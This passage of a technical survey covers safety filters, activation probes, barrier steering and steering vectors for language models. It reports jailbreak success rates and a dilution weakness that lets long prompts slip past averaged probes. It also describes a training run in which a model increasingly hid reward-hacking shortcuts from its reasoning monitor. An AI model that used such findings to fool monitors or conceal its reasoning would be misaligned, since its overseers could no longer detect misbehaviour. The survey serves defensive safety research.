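They tested the filter on models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of harmless answers on three collections of safety-related prompts. Controlled decoding, the comparison method, makes tokens with a higher V more likely instead of excluding those below a threshold.

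| Prompts | No filter | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Safe answers the filter was allowed to disturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The last column shows how loose the limit on needless interventions was in this test. The results also depend on a single judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both labelled the answers used to train V and evaluated the filtered answers. But the filter still performed well when V had random errors. When the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to V, the filter beat controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons.

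### Moving the barrier into the activations

BarrierSteer, which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Barrier Steering*, applies a barrier condition to activations. A small network b learns to give positive scores to activations from safe answers and negative scores to those from unsafe ones. Its boundary can curve, unlike the flat one in LiSeCo. The program scores the activation at layer 20 for every token. If the score is negative and isn't already rising fast enough, the program makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. Where the boundary is nearly flat, the corrected score is

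b(previous) − α·b(current)

Here b(previous) is the score at the last token, b(current) is the score the new activation would have without steering, and α plays the role of γ. Suppose the score was 0.3 at the last token and would now fall to −0.2, which is in the unsafe region. With α = 0.01, the value used in the main tests, the correction raises the score to 0.302. If the score was already −0.2 and would now fall to −0.3, the correction only raises it to −0.197. At this setting, BarrierSteer is therefore much better at keeping activations out of the unsafe region than at bringing them back.

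Tran and colleagues trained b on answers to nine kinds of adversarial prompt and tested it on the same nine kinds with new harmful requests. They also tested adaptive attacks, which are optimised against the defended model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless prompts the model refused, without and with steering.

| Model | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
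|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5%, 0.0% | 70%, 53% | 28.0%, 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 20% | 20.4%, 21.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 2% | 41.6%, 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 25% | 27.6%, 29.4% |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the familiar attacks, but its success against adaptive ones varied widely between models and, on Gemma-2-9B, between training runs. Most of the results support Tran and colleagues' claim that the models kept their abilities, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Raising α to 1 on that model cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to 3%, but also made it refuse 77% of harmless prompts.

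One test in BarrierSteer helps isolate the value of adjusting the correction to the activation. It used the same network b to decide when to act, but then applied either a fixed steering vector or directional ablation. Both worked much less well than BarrierSteer's correction, which takes 2.4 milliseconds to calculate for each token that needs steering.

Developers can also combine barriers. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers separately for different kinds of harm and merged them into one smooth function that is positive only if all 14 scores are positive. On Qwen2-1.5B, the share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% without steering to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier and 0.9% with all 14.

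Their theorem guarantees that the correction satisfies the barrier condition, assuming that b is smooth and that the latest change in the activation is a good local model of how it moves. As with LiSeCo, the guarantee applies to the learned score, not the text.

### Keeping a margin

A barrier function allows the score to come arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error in the score can hide a violation. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin ε with a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as the score approaches ε. One of their penalties is

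V(h) = log(h/(h − ε))

With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.22 at h = 0.5, 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The controller must keep this penalty from growing too large and raise h whenever h falls below a chosen target. If the classifier's score is wrong by at most 0.06, a margin of 0.1 still leaves a true margin of at least 0.04.

The method builds on a theoretical model by Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (*Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, 2025), in which activations change continuously from layer to layer. The controller steers only the first token, which influences the last token through attention. They proved that, for a given state, this gives enough control over the last token for almost every choice of attention weights. They left the design of the controller open and ran no experiments.

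Singh and colleagues further assume that the score is smooth, that the first token keeps its influence throughout, and that the correction can be as large as necessary. They also assume that the controller acts continuously, and that the run starts with enough clearance and does not lose it too fast. They checked the method on a toy transformer with two tokens, one attention head and activations confined to a circle.

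| Result | Barrier function | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the boundary | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Average control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Runs that became unsafe, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that became unsafe, disturbance of 0.1 | 55% | 18% |
| Runs that became unsafe, disturbance of 0.2 | 78% | 65% |

The margin helped against small disturbances but took 56 times as much effort. Even without a disturbance, 1.3% of runs breached the margin of 0.1. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the simulated controller acted at intervals instead of continuously. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models.

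### Why no filter works for every model

All these guarantees depend on an accurate score. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter can produce one.

Their main proof concerns filters on the prompt and assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. A prompt can likewise have a meaning that only a long computation reveals. The model has time for that computation, but a much faster filter does not, so the filter cannot tell such a prompt from a harmless one. This argument would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but that filter would need about as much computation to run, and somebody would have to make sure that it was safe.

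The result for outputs covers even filters that run for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues show that for any model, there can be a second model whose harmful outputs, under some standard of harm, look just like the first model's ordinary ones. The harm must be hard to recognise from the text, as in their example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. An output filter is easy to build for harm that is easy to recognise, such as a crude insult.

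These proofs rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't predict how often a filter will fail in ordinary use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in contrived ways, and a filter on a normal chatbot may still catch nearly all harmful output in practice. The proofs also cover only filters that work from prompts and answers alone. They don't apply to an activation probe, which uses the results of the model's own computation, but this doesn't show that a probe will succeed.

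Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether filtering reaches a limit in practice. They applied several kinds of filter to open and commercial models and allowed the filters increasing numbers of queries to find a low-risk answer. The rate of harmful outputs fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. One would expect this if a filter keeps missing the same kinds of harmful answer, because more queries don't improve its check.

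However, the experiment is weak evidence of a general floor. Dutt and colleagues identified harmful outputs by keyword, so some of the outputs still counted as harmful may be harmless text that contains suspicious words. Their filters also relied on simple rules. Any filter can reach zero harmful outputs by refusing everything, so a floor is hard to interpret without the rate of false refusals.

### What deployed filters achieve

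*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system for protecting its Claude models, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. According to *Exstill* (2026), the system cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

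Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt while the model is still writing. To reduce computation, they then tried a cascade, in which a classifier that needs less compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Paid testers attacked each system with requests related to weapons of mass destruction. An attack counted as a serious failure if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

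| System | Relative cost | Serious failures | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.67 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 1 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 0.19 | 5 | 569,000 |

At the first system's failure rate, testers would have found about four serious failures in 226,000 queries, so finding only two is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is better. The cascade uses little compute partly because its models are newer. Its first stage uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which runs on only about 10% of traffic, so the two together use about 43% as much as running the second stage on everything.

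Cascades reduce false refusals because they refuse an exchange only when both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly rejects 1% of those, only 0.1% of harmless exchanges are refused. But a cascade also misses every harmful exchange that either stage misses. If the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 10% of the rest, the cascade misses 11.8%.

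The final version uses a linear probe on Claude's activations as the first stage and a probe combined with a text classifier as the second. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single attack that obtained answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is strong evidence but not a guarantee. The paid testers found no such attack on the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did.

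Checking an answer while the model writes it creates many chances for a false alarm. If a probe wrongly fired on one token in 10,000, independently each time, it would interrupt nearly 5% of harmless 500-token answers. To reduce the effect of a single odd token, Cunningham and colleagues train their probes on scores averaged over a sliding window of tokens.

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) also reports tests of a cascade in which the probe accepts or rejects the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the probe can reject a prompt on its own, the cascade can catch prompts that the language model would miss. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though with wide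 margins of error. Another setting beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. None of these methods significantly reduced the success of adaptive attacks.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) explains that a wider uncertain range sends more cases to the compute-intensive classifier and lets fewer harmful ones through. In its tests, however, changing the width made almost no difference to accuracy on four of five tasks.

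OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower Safety Reasoner should examine. *Exstill* reports that the company sometimes runs the slower check asynchronously so that users don't have to wait for it. The check can then finish after the user has received the answer, too late to block it.

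## What can be observed at each point?

The filters that Anthropic and Google deploy combine measurements of activations and text. How much someone can learn from either depends on observability, which is whether they can work out the plant's state by recording its measurable outputs for a while.

### A state that the sensor misses

Take a plant with two state variables, the politeness p and the warmth q of a conversation, and a sensor that measures only p. At each step

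p(t+1) = 0.9·p(t)

q(t+1) = 0.5·q(t)

Suppose a system has two state variables, p and q, which evolve under the matrix A = diag(0.9, 0.5), and a sensor reads only p. If p starts at 1, the first three readings are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, whether q starts at 0, 2 or 200. More measurements don't help determine q, because q never affects p.

Now suppose that warmth adds to politeness at the next step:

p(t+1) = 0.9·p(t) + 0.2·q(t)

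If the readings are 1 and then 1.3, politeness accounts for 0.9 of the second reading, so warmth must account for the other 0.4. The starting value of q was therefore 0.4/0.2 = 2. The coupling makes the whole state observable with the same sensor.

Nosrati and colleagues give the general observability test for linear systems. The row C describes the sensor and is (1, 0) here. The observability matrix consists of the rows C, CA, CA² and so on, with as many rows as there are state variables. The plant is observable only if this matrix has full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Without the coupling, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), which are multiples of each other. The coupling changes the second row to (0.9, 0.2), which makes the rows independent.

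A plant can pass this test and still be hard to measure. An error of 0.05 in the reading of 1.3 would shift the estimate of q by 0.25. With a coupling of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the same error would shift it by 2.5, which is more than q itself.

### What a language model's text reveals

The rank test doesn't carry over to a transformer, which is nonlinear and outputs discrete tokens. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) therefore worked from the definition of observability. They distinguish the window of tokens that the model uses to predict the next one from its "mental state", the activations it computes from that window. They use "feelings", partly in jest, for internal states that leave no trace in the output.

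Suppose that the window holds four tokens and starts with a prompt that the observer hasn't seen. The observer knows half of the window after the model has written two tokens, and all of it after four. The plant is therefore reconstructible, meaning that the observer can recover its current state. It is not necessarily observable, which requires recovering the starting state, because the original prompt may remain unknown. If the observer also knows the prompt, it knows the whole window at every step. The activations are not hidden either, because the tokens and the weights together determine them.

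Liu and colleagues conclude that a language model without hidden prompts is generally observable from its text, meaning that the text determines the model's activations. A reader needs the weights to recompute those activations, and even then has to interpret thousands of numbers per token.

The argument fails when the system prompt is hidden, because the user no longer knows all of the input. To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with the same user prompt and many different hidden inputs, always taking the most probable token. Hidden inputs that produce the same text, over up to 100 tokens, form an indistinguishable set. If every such set had only one member, the text would identify the hidden input. The table gives the largest set as a share of all the hidden inputs tried.

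| What the user doesn't know | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden token at the start | 35% | 20% |
| A hidden vector, the average of 10 random tokens | 70% | 15% |
| How much of its last prediction the model carries forward in a hidden vector | 80% | 30% |

On GPT-2, up to 35 of the 100 possible hidden tokens produced the same text. Different hidden tokens still produced different activations, so a sensor inside the model could in principle have told them apart.

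A well-chosen user prompt can also improve observability. Liu and colleagues used gradient descent to find a one-vector prompt that made GPT-2's responses differ most across 1,000 hidden tokens. The largest set of indistinguishable tokens shrank to ten, or about 1%.

Two outputs that have matched so far can still differ later. In one example, LLaMA-2-7B began the same harmless explanation of language models under two hidden vectors, but under one of them it ended by sending the reader to a suspicious link. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards.

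These percentages are weak evidence of how well a user could guess a real system prompt. Several paragraphs of instructions usually affect the answer more than one extra token, which often leaves the most probable next word unchanged. Both models are also old and small by current standards.

### From the whole state to one feature

A controller rarely needs the whole state. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot-control models, introduces feature-observability, a narrower property that holds when a chosen feature can be read from the activations. The paper's observer is a linear map fitted to examples with known feature values, and it takes one matrix multiplication per forward pass.

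Researchers can check such an observer properly only if they know the true value of what it estimates. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) therefore trains a small transformer on tokens from two hidden Markov models, random processes with a changing hidden state, because exact formulas give the best possible estimate of that state after every token. When the researchers put imperfect estimates into a feedback loop and kept everything else fixed, the errors carried through to the control. In a separate comparison, control reduced the mean squared error on the target from 25.02 to 4.81, compared with 3.56 for a version with exact information. But the improvement did not show that the correction had acted along the intended internal direction.

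The classical theory applies more directly to Mamba models, which replace attention with a fixed-size state and use matrices to update it at each token. Nosrati and colleagues describe versions whose matrices are designed to have an observable form. These versions also predicted text better. In ordinary Mamba models the matrices vary with the input, so the rank test for fixed matrices isn't enough. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) instead scores each token by how strongly it changes the state, how long the change lasts and how much of it reaches the output.

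### Three places for a sensor

| Sensor | What it measures | Earliest reading | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | The request | Before the answer starts | What the model does with the request |
| Linear probe | Activations along a learned direction | Before the next token | Anything at right angles to that direction |
| Output classifier | The text or image itself | After part of the output exists | Harm that appears only later |

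A prompt classifier can support only feedforward control, and the same is true of a probe that runs only on the prompt's activations, as in the tests by Kramár and colleagues described below. To provide feedback, a probe has to keep measuring while the model writes.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that activations usually add no information about the outcome beyond what the text contains. An ideal text monitor that has everything that went into the model could recompute the activations. A probe's advantage is practical, because the model has already done most of the computation. The argument fails if the monitor lacks part of the input, such as a hidden system prompt, or doesn't know that someone has added a steering vector.

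Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* that a monitor can detect such a vector. They added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations with either a plus or a minus sign, and trained a monitor to tell which. The monitor could identify the sign from the activations, even though the text contained no clue to it.

In their main experiments, which concerned ordinary behaviour, they trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, and others used the same model's activations on an altered transcript. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models, AUROC was 0.96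 to 0.98 with the original activations, 0.95 to 0.97 with the same words in a different chat format, and 0.87 to 0.91 with paraphrases. Using the original activations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour.

### Probes against text monitors

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental health posts. The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, about as good as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. This saving assumes that the large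 model is already running, so its activations require no extra computation.

The largest text monitors did better than the probes, especially when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55%. Training the probes on as few as 32 examples from the new setting improved them noticeably, and with more examples they overtook the best prompted text monitor. The text monitors didn't get the same extra training, so the comparison doesn't show which kind adapts better.

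Kramár and colleagues compared how well probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and text classifiers detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The table shows how the classifiers performed on several kinds of prompt. The probes' training data contained no long prompts. "Rewritten" attacks hide the request in a story.

| Classifier | False alarms, long prompts | Missed: long attacks | Missed: attacks over several turns | Missed: known jailbreaks | Missed: rewritten attacks |
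|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

The averaged probe missed nearly every long attack because harmless tokens diluted the harmful ones. Suppose harmful tokens score +5, harmless ones score −1, and an average above 0 raises an alarm. Fifty harmful tokens in a prompt of 100 give an average of 2, but the same fifty in a prompt of 900,000 give almost exactly −1. Using the highest moving average avoids this dilution, but a long prompt then has many more chances to raise a false alarm. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.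 It was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on long attacks and known jailbreaks but missed about twice as many of the other two kinds. On an overall measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, its error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for Flash Lite.

Gao's comparison also covers monitors that use both text and activations. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of cases detected at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%.

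| Task | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a high-stakes request | 0.940, 38% | 0.945, 50% | 0.957, 64% |
| Predict a refusal | 0.899, 61% | 0.934, 72% | 0.935, 72% |
| Predict that an agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.786, 5% | 0.803, 5% | 0.799, 3% |

For high-stakes requests, the AUROCs are almost equal but the detection rates differ widely. The text monitor for that task used only word patterns, though, so using a language model might have removed the difference. For the other two tasks, the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

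Another probe for the agent task reached an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. This can happen if, for example, ten of 100 safe cases score higher than every unsafe case and the other 90 score lower. The AUROC is then 0.90, but any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe case also causes at least ten false alarms. A controller that intervenes above a threshold needs good separation at that threshold, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

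A threshold can also produce more false alarms on new cases than it was set to allow. On the agent task, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced 19% to 20% on new cases. Gao calculates that, even without such a shift, 95% confidence in a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent safe cases. On a fourth task, Gao had only 23 such cases for setting the threshold, so no threshold qualified.

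Other comparisons are mixed. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that activation probes beat three commercial language models, including o3-mini, at recognising harmful prompts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites several tasks on which probes matched or beat text monitors, but also a study in which access to activations did not help an agent that audits other models. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), access to activations adds little when the transcript already reveals the answer. The same paper cites a study of seven kinds of lie in which every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not reveal, where a probe would be most useful.

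Random noise in the sensor seems to be a minor problem by comparison. Batch size and numerical precision slightly change a model's activations, but *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that this flipped fewer than one in a thousand probe verdicts on prompts. During generation, the same noise sometimes changed which token the model chose, and the probe's verdict then changed because it was measuring a different answer.

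### What one reading mixes together

Correlated features cause larger errors. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged as high-stakes a question from someone who had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors. Without the word "emergency", it rated the same question as low-stakes. The researchers had removed training examples in which certain words gave away the answer, but the probe evidently still partly associated alarming words with real danger. Deception probes have a similar weakness. Some reach an AUROC above 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B, but *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that they partly respond to deception as a topic.

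Suppose an activation has two coordinates, danger and alarming vocabulary, and the learned direction is v = (0.8, 0.6). The harmless delivery question might be at (0, 2), and a calmly worded request for something dangerous might be at (1.5, 0). Both have a feature strength of 1.2, so a controller with a setpoint of zero subtracts 1.2·v from each.

| Request | Before | After | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
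| Harmless, alarming words | (0, 2) | (−0.96, 1.28) | 0 |
| Dangerous, calm words | (1.5, 0) | (0.54, −0.72) | 0 |

The loop reaches its setpoint for both requests, but it leaves more than a third of the danger in one and distorts the other unnecessarily. The reading cannot show this because a projection reduces the whole activation to one number. The 64-coordinate projection that Hong and colleagues use for video has the same limit to a lesser degree.

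A separate probe for vocabulary would distinguish the two requests. A second reading would also distinguish them if the features fade at different rates. With A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and no steering, the next reading would be 0.6 for the harmless request and 1.08 for the dangerous one. Interpreting the second reading requires a model of how each feature changes over time, which S-PID and A-LQR don't use to separate features that share a reading.

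### When training acts on the signal

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning can also be observed, between the activations and the final output. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a language model reading this reasoning can detect cheating on coding tasks far better than one that has only the actions and outputs. The monitor can be weaker than the model it checks. But the reasoning is useful for monitoring only as long as the model writes down what it is doing.

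Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have seen a large apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse.

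The penalty was probably the cause, because open discussion stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the process that set the penalty had no access to the reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Still, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

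Google's result concerns training, which changes the weights and so can teach a model to avoid detection. Steering at run time leaves the weights fixed, so the model learns nothing. But a developer can create a milder form of the same problem by adjusting a steering method until one probe stops raising alarms, because some of the settings that pass will have changed the probe's reading more than the model's behaviour. Testing the result with a sensor that wasn't used in the tuning would help to expose this.

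## How well does each intervention hold up when conditions change?

A developer can only tune and test a steering method on a sample of prompts. Users then reword their requests, switch to another subject or language, talk for hours and sometimes try to get around the restrictions. Random sampling gives different answers to the same request, and a robot's camera may produce noisy images. In control theory these are all disturbances, and the theory roughly predicts how well each kind of correction will work against them.

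| Disturbance | Fixed prompt | Fixed vector | Measured correction | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Mostly holds | Same push, varying effect | Holds if the reading keeps its meaning | Holds |
| New topic or language | Holds if the model understands it | Push may have the wrong size or direction | Adjusts the size, not the direction | Fails where the checker lacks training |
| Long conversation | Fades as other text accumulates | Push stays constant while opposing text grows | Push grows with the error | Holds, with more rejections |
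| Random sampling | Changes only the odds | Changes only the odds | Can respond from the next token | Can reject the bad sample |
| Hostile request | Attacker can override it | Enough contrary text outweighs it | Holds until the attack fools the probe | Holds until the attack fools the checker |
| Noise in a robot's camera | Doesn't address it | Suits one level of noise | Adjusts to the level | Can stop a bad movement but not supply a good one |

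The fixed prompt and the fixed vector are both feedforward corrections, but the prompt has the advantage that its effect on the activations can vary with the context, because the model processes it together with each new request. A filter doesn't depend on why an answer is bad, so it is less sensitive to how the request is worded.

Random sampling matters more as a conversation gets longer. If each answer from a steered model independently has a 95% chance of being the right kind, the model has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 turns. A stronger prompt or steering vector lowers the failure rate, but responding to a particular bad sample requires a check during or after the run.

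### Prompting against activation steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set up the comparison that much later work uses. They asked Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to follow everyday instructions while bringing in one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. For activation steering, they added a vector at one layer and chose its strength separately for each concept. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

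3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that scores 2 for the concept but 1 for relevance and 1 for fluency gets 1.2.

Prompting averaged 0.894 on the benchmark. Steering with the usual difference of averages scored 0.239, and the best activation method, which learned its direction from example answers, scored 0.543. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, scored 0.165, partly because the features were poorly labelled. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) labelled the features using tagged forum posts and came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA fine-tuning, but not to its result for prompting.

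The gap has narrowed since then. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to the activations by running the same answer with and without the prompt and subtracting. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas a constant vector pushes every token equally. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore adds

α · λ(x) · z, where λ(x) = max(0, wᵀx + b)

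Here z is a learned direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine which activations x receive a push. With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, an activation of (3, 2) gets a coefficient of 2 and one of (0.5, 2) gets 0. The push depends on the current activation, but PSR uses it to imitate a prompt and doesn't compare the activation with a setpoint to correct an error.

PSR applied at every layer beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. It scored higher because it expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three undesirable personality traits, such as sycophancy, and adjusted each steering method until its text was as coherent as the prompted text. The table shows how strongly the text then expressed the trait, out of 100.

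| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Most of the improvement over the simplest vector came from learning the vectors and applying them at every layer. Adjusting the strength for each token added little once every layer was used.

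Instructions about format and language were harder to replace with activation steering. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting achieved 85.7% accuracy and the best activation method 71.9%. Using both worked better than either alone. Adding a single-layer version of PSR to the prompt raised accuracy from 62–86% to 83–93% across the four models tested, but lowered coherence by up to six points out of 100.

### Side effects at similar strength

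To detect side effects, AxBench measures only relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attacks. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more damage on average.

This result alone doesn't show that prompting is more efficient, because stronger steering usually does more damage and the prompt had only one strength. A fairer comparison is with a method that has about the same effect as prompting. On Gemma-2-2B, one such method is RePS, which learns an activation intervention from preferred and rejected answers. It raised the concept score by 0.92, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but did several times as much damage to relevance and fluency. RePS lowered relevance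 by 0.48 and fluency by 0.17, while prompting lowered them by 0.11 and 0.01.

Steering methods vary widely in how much they reduce benchmark accuracy. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to be "motivational" through its internal features reduced its accuracy on the MMLU exam to 36.3%. The paper attributes such losses mainly to the way the method edits activations, since prompting for the same behaviours didn't cause the same losses. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations, largely preserved benchmark accuracy, except on Qwen2.5-3B, where accuracy dropped over part of the range of angles.

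A method that measures the activation can still cause side effects if its boundary is in the wrong place. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a method that steers by a decision boundary for honesty lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points. Activations from neutral text already fell on the wrong side of the boundary, so the method kept correcting harmless inputs. A setpoint can also conflict with another goal. In one case in *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering towards better moral judgement was associated with more social bias.

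### The same vector on another prompt

A vector can improve the average score and still do the opposite of what the developer wants on some prompts. Suppose it raises the score for the desired answer by 2 on seven prompts and lowers it by 1 on three. The average change is +1.1, even though the score falls on 30% of the prompts.

A steering vector can shift some inputs in the wrong direction, which *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) called "anti-steerability". It found that this affected almost half of the inputs in many of the least reliable datasets. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors built from several types of prompt all had a positive average effect, but 29% to 43% of test samples moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports 3% to 50%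 for individual datasets. These figures count any shift in the wrong direction, however small, so the model's final answer changed in fewer cases.

Anti-steerability is a serious problem for feedback too. It means g is negative for some prompts in the earlier equation y = g·u + d. A controller that measures feature strength cannot detect this, because adding v always raises the reading along v at that layer. S-PID could therefore reach its setpoint while the desired answer became less likely. A sensor on the output could reveal the problem, but the controller would then have to reverse its correction.

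*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering with the strength set once and never retuned. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a vector meant to reduce hallucination raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.59 to 0.78. The probability fell to 0.72 with a different prompt template, 0.67 with an added role instruction and 0.49 with the prompt in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. Some changes helped. For refusal on Llama-2-13B-Chat, an added role instruction raised the probability from 0.75 to 0.86.

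A low score on the Base64 test could mean that the vector stopped working or that a small model couldn't read the question, because Ding and colleagues compare steered answers to encoded prompts with steered answers to ordinary ones. On refusal, they tested two steering methods on four models. None of the eight combinations met their standard for control, even on ordinary prompts, and only one met their standard for robustness.

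Changing the language often leaves the intended effect in place but increases the damage. Yang and colleagues chose the best strength for each method on English prompts, then tested that strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. Each pair gives the English figure, then the average for the other four languages.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain retained |
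|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 | 100% |
| PSR, every layer | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 | 92% |
| RePS | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.48, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.43 | 57% |
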